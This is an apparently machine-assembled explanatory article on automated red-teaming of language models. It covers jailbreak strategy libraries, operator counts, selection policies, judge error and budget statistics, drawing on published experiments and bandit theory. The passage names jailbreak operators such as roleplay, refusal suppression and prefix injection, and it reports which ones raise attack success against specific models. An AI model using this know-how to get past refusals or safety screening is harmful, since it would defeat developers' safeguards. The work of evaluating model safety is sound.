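# Why larger strategy libraries can make automated red-teaming less effective

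## How automated red-teaming uses a library of strategies

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. For AI models, this usually means trying to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, or to obey instructions that an outsider has planted in a document the model reads. In automated red-teaming, one program writes the attacks, the model under test answers them, and another program classifies which answers are failures. Developers use the results to estimate how safe the model is and to gather training examples for the next version.

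Most automated red-teaming software draws on a library of known strategies, and these libraries have grown quickly. A bigger library sometimes makes a test worse, because the number of attempts is limited and each attempt used on a weak strategy leaves one fewer for a strong strategy. Whether this loss, called dilution, outweighs the benefit of the new strategies depends on how the search works and what the tester is trying to measure.

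### The loop

The model under test is the *target*, and the model or program that writes the test attacks is the *attacker*. A *goal* is one harmful behaviour that the test tries to elicit, usually from a public benchmark such as HarmBench or JailbreakBench. A *strategy* is a described, reusable approach to attacking the target. An *operator*, which some papers call a mutator, is a procedure that turns an existing attempt into a new one. The *library* is the set of strategies or operators available to the search. A typical run goes like this:

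1. Choose a goal.
2. Choose a strategy or operator from the library.
3. Have the attacker generate an attempt.
4. Send the attempt to the target and collect the reply.
5. Have the judge score the reply.
6. Store the result, so that later choices can draw on it.
7. Return to step 2 until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out.

The rule behind step 2 is the *selection policy*. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) includes a very simple one that sorts the attacks by past success and runs them in that order. The policy in *AdversaBench* (2026) learns as it runs. Four times in five, it reuses the operator that has done best so far on the current goal's category, and otherwise it picks at random. Zymet, Luo and colleagues use a much more elaborate policy in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026). Their software draws 500 random combinations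 of request and tactic, uses a small neural network to predict which will succeed, and sends only the most promising one to the attacker. It then retrains the network on the verdict from that attempt.

The *judge* is the model or rule that determines whether a reply counts as a failure of the target. Formally, it maps each reply to 1 or 0, but that result is often based on a finer scale. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' *OpenRT* (2026), a framework for running many published attacks, the judge scores each reply from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the tester sets the score at which an attack counts as successful. Wang and colleagues set it at 5. A threshold of 4 would have given the same or higher success rates for the same replies.

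The *budget* is the number of attempts or queries the search may use, per goal or in total. *AdversaBench* stops after five iterations on each starting prompt. Some papers instead count tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

### What can grow

"A larger library" can mean at least three things, and a finding about one does not automatically hold for the others.

In a mutation-based search, a larger library means more mutation operators. The software picks one operator at each step, so adding a new one leaves fewer steps for the old ones unless the selection policy learns to avoid it. These libraries tend to be small. *AdversaBench* has five operators. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) started with nine candidates and kept five because the other four did not help.

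Other systems keep a store of strategies and retrieve a few for each goal. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that searches recent research papers for new attacks, writes code for the promising ones and tests them on a sample of HarmBench goals. If an attack succeeds less than 30 percent of the time, the agent reworks it. The system then keeps a running record of how each attack performs, alone and in combination. Stores can be very large. Zymet and colleagues used 13,311 tactics and 50,500 harmful requests, and they count more than 8 trillion ways to combine one request with two tactics. A strategy that is never retrieved uses no attempts, so the main concern with a store is whether the system can find the right strategy among all the others.

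A quality-diversity search keeps an archive, which is a grid of categories, such as types of harm crossed with styles of attack, that stores the best attack found in each cell. Enlarging the archive adds cells to fill. This changes the goal of the search, whereas adding operators or stored strategies changes how the search is done.

### The case for a larger library

The usual argument for adding strategies to a library is strong, because models are vulnerable to different attacks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the Mousetrap attack succeeded on 97.5 percent of goals against GPT-5.2 and on none against Claude Haiku 4.5. The MML attack succeeded on 4.5 percent against GPT-5.2 and 75 percent against Claude Haiku 4.5. A tester with only Mousetrap would have judged Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly safe and GPT-5.2 highly vulnerable, and a tester with only MML would have concluded the opposite.

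Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, found the same unevenness within single models. They ran 30 published attacks on ten target models and used the same judge to score them all. Against GPT-OSS-120B, half of the attacks never succeeded and the average success rate was about 9 percent, but one attack succeeded 82 percent of the time and another 51 percent. A library without those two attacks would have made the model look considerably safer than it is.

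Defences also change. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* ranked the same 30 attacks by past success and ran the top five against GPT-5.2. At least one of the five broke the target on 77 percent of goals. When LlamaGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful content, was added, the figure fell to 19 percent. The attack that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the best. A tester who had kept only the top five would have discarded it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern at OpenAI, where an attacker and its targets were trained against each other. The attacker found a strategy, the targets learned to resist it, the success rate dipped, and the attacker moved on to something else.

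In all these cases, including a useless strategy in the library wastes some attempts, but leaving out a strategy means missing every failure that only it would have found, whatever the budget.

### Four meanings of "less effective"

Almost every paper reports an *attack success rate* (ASR), but papers calculate it differently. Zymet and colleagues divide successes by attempts. Wallace and colleagues measure the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds, and plot it against the number of queries. These two rates can be far apart. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts, most of them manual, on a public platform of hacking challenges. Only 1.97 percent of the attempts succeeded, but in 48.79 percent of cases where a user took on a challenge, the user eventually solved it.

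If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a published comparison in which one method scored 89 percent with 392 attempts at each goal and another scored 31 percent with one attempt. A method that works one time in a hundred has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

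They also ran an experiment that varied only the settings that control how random a target's replies are. The share of single attempts that succeeded stayed near 20 percent across most settings, but the share of goals broken at least once in 49 attempts rose because the successes were spread over more goals. Many goals became somewhat harder to break, but a larger number went from practically impossible to merely unlikely to break on any one attempt, which is enough for a success over 49 attempts. A new strategy can also spread successes over more goals if it succeeds where the old ones fail, a property known as complementarity.

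A tester may care more about the number of distinct failures found than about either rate, since a developer learns little from more examples of a known problem. Counting distinct failures requires a rule for when two failures are the same, and there is no standard one. Wang and colleagues measure the average difference in meaning between successful attacks. Zymet and colleagues also count how many different requests the search used.

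The last outcome is the accuracy of the safety estimate, or how close the reported figure is to the truth about the target. A search can miss real failures and make the target look too safe, while the judge can err in either direction. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected single-attempt ASR as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. In their example, two targets each fail half the time and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both. Its mistakes are mostly false flags on one target and mostly missed failures on the other, so the first scores 60 percent and the second 46. Judges also make different mistakes on different attacks, so a new strategy can raise the measured ASR merely by provoking strange replies that the judge misreads. Repeated attempts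 make false flags a bigger problem. If a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless replies, independently each time, 50 attempts per goal would make a perfectly safe target appear to fail on 64 percent of goals.

An invented example shows how these outcomes can differ. Suppose a test has 100 goals and always makes four attempts at each, split equally among the strategies in the library. Strategy A succeeds half the time on 60 of the goals and never on the other 40. Strategy B succeeds one time in five on those 40 and never on the first 60. Strategies C and D never succeed, and the judge makes no mistakes.

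| Library | Attempts that succeed | Goals broken within four attempts | Groups of goals with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 56% | 1 |
| A and B | 19% | 59% | 2 |
| A, B, C and D | 9.5% | 38% | 2 |

Adding B cuts the success rate per attempt by more than a third. It also breaks slightly more goals and exposes a weakness that A could not find, so whether the test became "less effective" depends on the measure used. Adding C and D lowers both rates and exposes no new weaknesses, so it only dilutes the library. An attacker who knew which strategy suited which goal would break about 80 percent of the goals in four attempts. All three libraries give a lower figure, which understates the risk, and the largest gives less than half of it, although the target is the same.

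### Why the budget binds

Adding strategies to a library has become easy, but running them still takes a lot of resources. With unlimited attempts and a perfect judge, the software could try every strategy on every goal, so a larger library could only find more successful attacks.

*OpenRT* includes 37 attack methods, while the earlier frameworks that Wang and colleagues list have between 4 and 19. Fang and colleagues' system turns a published paper into a working attack in 28.2 minutes on average, with no human effort. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe a toolkit from the security company Dreadnode with more than 45 attacks and more than 450 ways of transforming a prompt, which makes over 20,000 possible pairings. They argue that the more techniques there are, the harder it becomes for human testers to use them well. Dreadnode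 has an interest in this claim because its product chooses techniques for testers, but the number of pairings supports it.

Running 30 attacks on the 100 goals of JailbreakBench takes 3,000 runs, and the tester has to start again for each new combination of model and defence. The expense depends on the attack. *AMT-X* (2026) reports a cost of about 6.7 cents per attack, most of it for the target's replies. At that price the 3,000 runs would cost about $200, which is hardly prohibitive. More elaborate searches can require far more computation. *Learning to Coordinate* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave seven methods up to 8 million tokens per goal, and in its main set-up they used between 2.45 and 5.60 million on average. Over 159 goals with three runs each, the method that used the most would need about 2.7 billion tokens for a single target. Between 88 and 96 percent of the tokens went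 on planning and writing attacks, and very little on the target or the judge. The method that queried the target most often also used the fewest tokens, so which method looks efficient can depend on whether the budget is counted in queries or tokens.

Limits on time and queries also restrict how many of the possible risks a test can reach. The attack in *PIArena* (2026), which starts from a curated library of strategies, takes about eight seconds per test case. It needs roughly one iteration against the weakest defence and 4.6 against the strongest, so a fixed budget covers the fewest test cases on the targets that are hardest to break. In the exercises that *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviews, human testers had between 30 minutes and two weeks, while software attackers typically had a maximum number of queries.

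Choosing strategies well also takes compute. One policy in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* has a language model read short descriptions of all 30 attacks and rank them for each goal. Against GPT-5.2, the ranking used about 11,900 tokens per goal, while the attacks themselves used about 3,400. Caching made roughly nine-tenths of the ranking model's input cheaper to process, but the list of descriptions still grows with every strategy added to the library.

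## Experiments that change the number of attack operators

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues tested library size directly by giving their attack program, ContextualJailbreak, between three and nine operators and counting the goals it achieved. Success rose slightly with the fourth operator and then drifted down. The drop is small enough to be chance, and in most other papers that vary the number of operators, more operators worked better.

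### From three operators to nine

ContextualJailbreak works on one goal at a time. At each step it picks an operator at random and passes it to the attacker, along with up to two earlier attempts, their scores and the judge's reasons. A small model gives obvious refusals a score of 0, and a larger model scores every other reply from 0 to 5. The search ends when a reply scores 5 or after 100 attempts. Since every operator is equally likely, a full run of 100 attempts uses each one about 33 times in a library of three and about 11 times in a library of nine.

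Three of the nine candidate operators, labelled roleplay, scenario and expand, came from *PAPILLON* (2024), an earlier program of the same kind. The team ran all nine together and ranked them by how often each one raised a goal's score and by final success. They then built up the library one operator at a time, starting with the three from *PAPILLON* as a fixed baseline, regardless of rank, and adding the other six from most to least effective. The team tested each library against gpt-oss:20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 50 HarmBench goals chosen to represent a pool of 278.

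| Operators | Added at this size | Goals reaching the top score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | roleplay, scenario, expand | 86% | 74–93% |
| 4 | troubleshooting | 90% | 79–96% |
| 5 | mechanistic | 88% | 76–94% |
| 6 | semantic | 82% | 69–90% |
| 7 | reverse engineering | 82% | 69–90% |
| 8 | decomposition | 80% | 67–89% |
| 9 | reformulation | 85.7% | 73–93% |

The last column gives Wilson intervals, which are not in the paper. They show the range of true success rates that fit each result reasonably well, and they work better than the textbook formula when a rate is close to 100 percent.

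The version with four operators had the highest final score, but Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues preferred the one with five because it did better across the whole range of budgets. They wrote that the last four candidates suggested "redundancy or increased search noise". An operator is redundant if it produces nearly the same attempts as the others. Search noise could mean that weak operators use up attempts, or that their output gets into the examples that guide later attempts.

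The attempts lost to added operators could alone explain most of the decline. In a separate analysis of budgets, the five-operator version brought 78 percent of goals to the top score after 50 attempts and 90 percent after 100. In a library of eight, those five operators get about 62 of the 100 attempts. If the other three contributed nothing, linear interpolation between those figures gives 81 percent, close to the observed 80. The same calculation gives 86 percent for six operators, 83 for seven and 79 for nine, though the library of nine did better than that. This rough calculation shows that the extra operators need not have done any harm beyond using up attempts.

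The researchers also counted how often each operator in the five-operator version raised a goal to a new best score, across four targets. Troubleshooting led at every score from 1 to 4, though at 4 it was only slightly ahead of mechanistic, 43 cases to 41. Expand led at the top score with 46, followed by scenario with 39, mechanistic with 36, troubleshooting with 35 and roleplay with 27. The researchers concluded that troubleshooting and mechanistic make progress on goals that the target resists, while expand completes the attack.

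That reading may be too simple. The paper says it credits an operator with a threshold when the operator first brings a goal to that score or higher. A goal that reaches 5 has also reached 4, so the totals should never rise with the score, but they rise from 67 at score 1 to 183 at score 5. Each attempt was probably counted only under the exact score it received. If so, many goals jumped straight to 5, and expand may be good at producing a top score without help from the other operators.

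The differences between targets are easier to interpret. Troubleshooting accounted for 3 of the 46 top scores on llama3.1:70B, the fewest of the five operators, but 14 of 40 on gpt-oss:120B, the most. A tester who pruned the library using only results from llama3.1:70B would have removed the operator with the most top scores on gpt-oss:120B.

### How much of the pattern could be chance

With 50 goals, each goal accounts for two percentage points. The best library reached the top score on 45 goals and the worst on 40, and their intervals overlap substantially. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these, gives a p-value of about 0.26, so a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time if the two libraries were equally good. This p-value overstates the evidence because the two libraries were chosen for having the highest and lowest of seven results. A chi-squared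 test on all seven gives a p-value of about 0.8, and a test for a steady decline from three operators to nine gives about 0.3.

These tests assume that each library was run on its own random sample of goals, but all the libraries were run on the same 50. A paired test would make better use of the data. Goals that are easy for every library or hard for every library don't help to tell the libraries apart. McNemar's test compares two libraries using only the goals that one broke and the other did not.

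The paper reports only totals, but these are enough to show that a paired test could not reach the usual 0.05 significance threshold. The p-value would be lowest, at 0.06, if the eight-operator library missed five goals that the four-operator library broke and broke no new ones. It would be highest, at 0.30, if the eight-operator library missed ten such goals and broke five new ones.

The results are also uncertain because the same library would probably score differently if the team ran it again. The target's replies were deterministic, but the program chose operators at random and the attacker wrote at a temperature of 1.0, so its output varied. The appendix lists these settings but reports no repeated runs. For five operators on gpt-oss:20B, the paper reports that 88 percent of goals reached the top score in the ablation, 90 percent in the budget analysis and 96 percent in a comparison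 of input formats. It does not state whether these figures came from separate runs. If they did, the result moved by eight points with no change to the library, almost as much as the ten points between the best and worst libraries.

*PAPILLON* reports that its success rate against Gemini-Pro fell from 82 percent with a limit of 100 queries per goal to 72 percent with 125 and 68 percent with 150. Raising the limit cannot make the same search less successful, because any success within the first 100 queries still counts. The 14-point fall must therefore come mainly from differences between runs.

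The figure for nine operators, 85.7 percent, is also odd, because no whole number of goals out of 50 produces it. However, 42 out of 49 does, so one goal was probably missing from that run. Counting it as a failure would give 84 percent, and counting it as a success would give 86. Either way, the recovery from eight operators to nine amounts to only two or three goals. It still does not fit well with the idea that library size itself reduces effectiveness, since the ninth operator had ranked last.

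### One ranking and one target

The experiment tested only one library of each size, and the later additions were the operators that had already looked weakest, so average quality fell as the library grew. Adding operators in this order is a sensible way to decide when to stop, but it cannot show whether a library of nine would do worse than a library of five if the operators were equally good.

The ranking came from a preliminary run of the same search, apparently on the same goals. Some operators will have ranked highly because they happened to suit those goals, which would also help the small libraries in the main test. The small libraries' advantage might shrink on new goals. The paper's headline results use the same 50 goals, so the evaluation doesn't show how well the chosen five operators do on goals that weren't used to choose them.

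In *AdversaBench*, an operator called inject_distractor earned an average reward of 1.00 on reasoning and tool-use tasks but only 0.33 on instruction-following tasks, so it could rank near the top with one mix of goals and near the bottom with another. The paper's "Operator Ablation" section calculates each operator's average reward from saved records and never changes the number of operators. Each operator was used between 2 and 16 times. The two with perfect averages were used four times and twice, which is too few to justify keeping or dropping an operator.

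Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues chose gpt-oss:20B because a weaker model, qwen3-8B, would have been less informative. A harder target than gpt-oss:20B might have been better still. With five operators, 48 percent of goals on gpt-oss:20B reached the top score within 10 attempts and 90 percent within 100, compared with 28 and 72 percent on gpt-oss:120B. Wasted attempts should lower the success rate more on gpt-oss:120B, because the search is still finding many new successes when the budget runs out. But a harder target also leaves more unbroken goals where an unusual operator could succeed. It is hard to say in advance which effect would be larger.

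### How judge mistakes build up

False successes build up over repeated attempts, so a search that allows 100 attempts per goal needs a very accurate judge. If the judge has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent per attempt and its mistakes are independent, a perfectly safe target would appear to fail on 9.5 percent of goals. At a rate of 1 percent, it would appear to fail on 63 percent.

These mistakes also hide differences between libraries. A library that breaks fewer goals makes more attempts, so it collects more false successes. If one library truly breaks 90 percent of goals and another breaks 80, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent raises the measured results to about 91 and 82 percent. A rate of 1 percent raises them to 96 and 93, which narrows the gap from 10 points to 3.

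A judge's overall accuracy does not measure how serious this problem is, because it combines false alarms with missed failures. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) chose a judge that was 94.71 percent accurate on labelled examples. The problem is less serious in their attack, which tries one jailbreak on each harmful request, than it would be in a search that can try 100 times and keep the best result.

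All these projections are only a guide, since real mistakes are not independent. A judge may repeatedly misclassify one kind of reply, which concentrates the false successes on a few goals and lowers the total. A search that learns from the judge can instead raise the total. ContextualJailbreak, for example, favours high-scoring attempts when it picks examples for the attacker, so it may drift towards replies that the judge scores too highly. Some goals are also harder to judge than others. The three-judge panel in *AdversaBench* disagreed on 33 percent of instruction-following cases and none of the reasoning cases.

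Checking the successes by hand takes little work. ContextualJailbreak stops at the first top score, so a person would need to read at most 50 replies for each library. *PAPILLON* reports a similar check, in which 30 volunteers agreed with the judge on all 166 cases that scored at least 8 out of 10, the program's threshold for success. With no errors in 166 cases, the true share of false successes was probably below 2 percent. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues left human checking for future work, so nobody knows how many of their 40 to 45 successes per library were real.

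### Experiments that favour more operators

Other papers mostly found that adding operators helped, although many of them started from very small libraries. *PAPILLON* tested its program with one, two and three operators on seven targets, with up to 100 queries per goal. The average share of goals on which the attack succeeded rose from 66 percent with one operator to 75 percent with two and 87 percent with three. On GPT-4, it rose from 34 to 46 to 80 percent. The only drop was on Vicuna-7B, which went from 100 percent to 96 percent with two operators and returned to 100 percent with three.

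Part of the reason is that the third operator, expand, reuses attempts that have already worked on other goals, which the first two don't do. The jump on GPT-4 is too large to attribute to chance. The gain on Gemini-Pro, from 62 to 82 percent, is less certain, because the full set of operators reached only 68 percent in the later run with 150 queries.

*GPTFUZZER* (2023) tested five operators together and each one alone against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each search looked for templates, which are reusable attacks with a slot for the goal, and its score was the percentage of 100 goals that its best template achieved. The single operators scored between 23 and 47 percent, and all five together scored 60 percent.

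*PAPILLON* and *GPTFUZZER* are consistent with the ContextualJailbreak results, where the fourth operator also seemed to help. Neither provides much evidence about the effect of going from five operators to nine.

*TurboFuzzLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) provides the strongest evidence in favor of a larger operator set. It added five operators to the five in *GPTFUZZER* and tested the combined set against GPT-4o on 200 HarmBench goals. The test was limited to 4,000 queries in total, or about 20 per goal, far fewer than the 100 attempts that ContextualJailbreak allowed.

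| Version of TurboFuzzLLM | Goals broken |
|---|---|
| All operators | 98% |
| Without expand after | 95% |
| Without few shots | 93% |
| Without inject prefix | 83% |
| Without refusal suppression | 69% |
| Without transfer mutation | 61% |
| Without any of the five new operators | 54% |
| All operators, chosen at random | 75% |

Removing an operator never helped, and removing all five lowered the success rate by 44 points, far more than chance could explain with 200 goals. The full version learns which operators work and favours them, which should protect it from dilution. But this cannot fully explain its advantage, because the larger set still broke 75 percent of goals with operators chosen at random, while the original five broke only 54 percent with the learned policy.

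Which operators are added probably matters more than how many. TurboFuzzLLM added simple techniques that were already known to work but were missing from the original set. By contrast, the last four operators added in ContextualJailbreak had ranked lowest of nine before the test began. TurboFuzzLLM also limits the time spent on bad templates. It normally tries each new template on many goals, but it stops early if the template fails on a tenth of them. Without this rule, success fell to 31 percent, a bigger loss than from removing all five new operators. A program that abandons bad templates quickly can use more operators that sometimes produce them, because each failure wastes fewer attempts.

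Published ablations are also biased toward showing that the full set of operators tends to perform best, because they usually start from a finished system and remove parts that the developers had already decided to keep. Operators that the developers tried and rejected do not appear. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues are unusual in reporting results for operators they later discarded.

Two smaller studies provide limited further evidence. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) compared three versions of an attack, each with ten operations per round: ten uses of one operator, ten of another, or five of each. The mixture lowered the target's refusal rate fastest, and this advantage did not come from using more operations. The study ran each version five times. *ForgeDAN* (2025) found that a basic mutation method still produced effective attacks, and credited the full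 set of operators with making the attacks more diverse and stable.

*GPTFUZZER* also includes a result that favours a smaller library, though of starting templates rather than operators. The experiment used 46 goals that none of 77 human-written templates had broken on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Starting from the five templates with the best record, the search broke all 46 goals in an average of about 22 queries. Starting from all 77, it broke 43 and needed about 178 queries. This comparison avoids the main problem with the ContextualJailbreak ranking because no template had broken any of the 46 goals, so the five must have been chosen for their success on other goals.

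The extra templates mostly slowed the search. A longer search used 50,000 queries in total to look for templates that would work across 100 goals. The best template it found succeeded on 60 percent of goals when the search started from the full library and 57 percent when it started from the small one. The top five templates together did better with the small library, succeeding on 96 percent of goals against 87 percent with the full library.

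### What an adequate experiment would need

An experimenter could separate the effect of library size from that of operator quality by drawing the operators at random, so that they would be equally good, on average, at every size. Nine candidates make 84 possible libraries of three and 126 of five, and drawing a new library for each goal would cover many of these combinations without running them all. A ranked sequence like the one in ContextualJailbreak would still be worth running because it resembles how testers build libraries, but the operators should be ranked on different goals from those used in the test. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues drew from a pool of 278 goals, which could be split into 78 for ranking and 200 for the test.

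The experiment should also compare several selection policies. In *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (2026), random choice from a fixed library of strategies succeeded 94 percent of the time and took 3.24 queries on average, while a planner that adapted its choices succeeded every time and took 1.90. Some strategies never succeeded, but the planner rarely picked them, so they had little effect on its results. A reasonable minimum would be to compare random choice, a simple learning rule such as the one in *AdversaBench*, and a fixed order based on past success. Drawing a new library for each goal suits a policy that starts afresh each time, but a policy that learns across goals would need the same library for a whole batch.

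If the program records every attempt, the experimenter can use a single run to get results after 10, 25, 50 and 100 attempts, as Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues did in their budget analysis. Testing several budgets matters because a large library may look worse after 10 attempts and better after 100.

Experiments should test every library on the same goals, and use many more than 50. An unpaired test needs about 200 goals per library to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 90 and 80 percent at the usual 0.05 threshold. A paired test could need fewer, about 110 if 12 percent of goals were broken only by the smaller library and 2 percent only by the larger. Judge mistakes raise the number. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent per attempt and 100 attempts per goal, the unpaired test would need about 600 goals per library, so checking the successes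 by hand would be less work.

Repeated runs are also useful because they show how much of a difference between libraries comes from the attacker's random choices. But they cannot replace extra goals, because running the same 50 goals five times does not show how the libraries would do on other goals.

An experiment with four library sizes, three selection policies, three runs and 200 goals would take at most 720,000 attempts per target. Shukla and colleagues judged about 12 million replies in their study of 70 jailbreaks on 15 targets, so the experiment could include several targets. At least one should be hard enough that many goals remain unbroken even with the best library.

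The results should include both the share of goals broken and the share of attempts that succeed. *Conceal, Reconstruct, Jailbreak* (2026) similarly reports both the share of goals broken in at least one of five trials and the average success rate over the five. If a larger library lowers the success rate per attempt but breaks just as many goals, its weak operators waste attempts without causing the tester to miss anything at that budget.

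## What probability and bandit theory predict

How much those wasted attempts matter depends mostly on the budget. For the simplest kind of search, the loss follows from a short formula.

### Dilution under random choice

Suppose a search picks an operator at random for every attempt, as ContextualJailbreak does. On a particular goal, each operator has its own chance of success per attempt, so an attempt with a randomly chosen operator succeeds with probability *m*, the average of those chances over the whole library. If the attempts are independent and the chances never change, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the probability of at least one success in *B* attempts as 1 − (1 − *m*)^*B*.

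The number of operators affects this result only through their average success rate. A new operator helps on a goal if its success rate on that goal is higher than the existing average. If its rate is lower, it brings the average down, even if it sometimes succeeds.

If five operators each succeed 3 percent of the time, a search with 100 attempts breaks a goal 95 percent of the time. Adding four operators that never work lowers the average success rate, *m*, from 3 percent to 1.67 percent, and the search then breaks the goal 81 percent of the time. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues tested libraries of these two sizes and measured a drop of only about two percentage points. The four operators they added probably worked sometimes, although a test on 50 goals could easily understate the drop.

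Adding useless operators has almost the same effect as making fewer attempts. Four-ninths of the attempts go to waste, so the library of nine needs about 180 attempts to match what the library of five does in 100. The gap between the two is widest, at 22 points, after about 44 attempts. At 300 attempts it is less than one point, because both libraries break nearly everything.

Rotating through the operators in a fixed order is never worse than picking at random, provided the budget covers whole rotations, because rotation guarantees the good operators their share of attempts. With two attempts and two operators, one that works 90 percent of the time and one that never works, rotation succeeds 90 percent of the time and random choice succeeds 70 percent of the time. With 100 attempts and low success rates, the difference is usually less than one percentage point.

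### Goals that only a new operator can break

So far the added operators have had no benefits. Now suppose that some goals resist all five original operators, and that one of the four new ones has a 5 percent chance of breaking them each time it is used. The large library breaks 43 percent of these goals within 100 attempts, while the small library never breaks any.

The larger library breaks more goals overall only if resistant goals are common enough. If its success rate is *L* points lower on ordinary goals and *G* points higher on resistant ones, resistant goals must make up more than *L* / (*L* + *G*) of the total. With 100 attempts, *L* is about 14 and *G* about 43, so the threshold is about a quarter.

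| Attempts per goal | Ordinary goals, five operators | Ordinary goals, nine operators | Resistant goals, nine operators | Break-even share of resistant goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 15% | 5% | 67% |
| 50 | 78% | 57% | 24% | 47% |
| 100 | 95% | 81% | 43% | 25% |
| 300 | 99.99% | 99.4% | 81% | 0.8% |

The break-even share of resistant goals falls quickly as the budget grows. With 10 attempts per goal, a tester does better with the small library unless at least two-thirds of the goals are resistant. With 300 attempts, the large library is better even if only one goal in 100 is resistant. Two papers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same operators only because they used different budgets.

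Most of the loss comes from the three operators that never work on anything. If the tester adds only the useful one, the library of six breaks 92 percent of ordinary goals and 57 percent of resistant ones within 100 attempts, and the break-even share drops to about 5 percent. Even rough screening of new operators therefore helps a lot, provided it includes goals the existing library can't break, because screening on ordinary goals alone would reject the useful operator along with the other three.

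### Goals of unequal difficulty

The formula applies to one goal at a time, and real goals differ in difficulty. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined records of repeated attacks on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B, using 159 HarmBench prompts. On each prompt, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The attempts were independent samples by design, so the result does not apply to searches that learn from earlier attempts.

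The average over all prompts improved much more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this happens when enough goals have a success chance very close to zero. Attacks achieve the easy goals early, so most of the remaining goals are very hard. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt eventually succeeded against it. It had no such group of very hard goals, so its average rose faster than a power law.

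Dilution can therefore last much longer than the worked example suggests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread of success chances with a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. A small value of its parameter α means that many goals have chances near zero. After a large number of attempts *N*, the share of goals still unbroken is roughly proportional to *N*^(−α). If useless operators cut every goal's chance to five-ninths of what it was, the unbroken share rises by a factor of about (9/5)^α, and this factor does not shrink as the budget grows.

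In one simulation, Feng and colleagues set α to 0.4 and β to 4, which gives an average success chance of 9 percent per attempt. If we apply that distribution to the earlier example, the success rate across goals after 100 attempts is 74 percent with five operators and 67 percent with nine. The rates are 83 and 78 percent after 300 attempts, and 89 and 87 percent after 1,000. The gap starts smaller than in the example with equal goals, but it is still more than four points at 300 attempts.

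The same model explains why rankings can reverse. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, the Augmentation attack trailed ADV-LLM at one attempt per goal but led it at 15. An attack that often works on a few goals can lead at first, then fall behind one that occasionally works on many. Their method used 100 attempts to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. A tester could use it to forecast whether a larger library would catch up given more attempts, but would have to fit the curve separately for each library because the parameters describe one combination of goals, attack, target and judge.

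### Attempts that build on one another

Many searches start each attempt from the best earlier ones, so the chance of success changes as the search proceeds. Suppose a goal takes two steps. Operator A completes the first step 20 percent of the time, and operator F then completes the second 20 percent of the time. A search with only F never succeeds. A search that chooses at random between A and F has a 92 percent chance of succeeding within 40 attempts, although no attempt with A counts as a success. A tester who judged operators by their final successes would remove A, making the goal impossible to reach.

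Dilution is also more severe when success takes several steps. Adding two useless operators to A and F lowers the chance of success from 92 to 60 percent. A one-step goal that started at 92 percent would fall only to 71 percent.

These figures assume that a useless attempt leaves earlier progress intact. The search needs 20 attempts on average with A and F alone, and 40 with two useless operators added. It would need 240 if every use of a useless operator also erased earlier progress. Extra operators can slow a search far more if it overwrites good attempts than if it keeps them. ContextualJailbreak favors high-scoring examples, which should prevent most of this extra slowdown as long as the judge's scores are reliable.

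### Learning which strategies work

Most of these losses come from choosing at random, and a search could instead learn to avoid the weak operators. The standard model for this is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each strategy is one machine, or arm, and each attempt is one play. The central difficulty, described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), is that the player sees only the result of the arm just played, so finding out whether another arm is better takes another play. Trying every strategy on every request would require *K* times as many queries, and Shukla and colleagues used bandits to avoid this.

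*Regret* is the number of successes that the player loses, on average, by not using the best single arm every time. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, write it as a sum in which each arm contributes the gap between its success rate and the best arm's, multiplied by the expected number of times the player uses it. Under random choice, regret grows in proportion to the number of attempts, because the player never stops using weak arms. In the nine-operator example, regret is 1.3 successes per 100 attempts.

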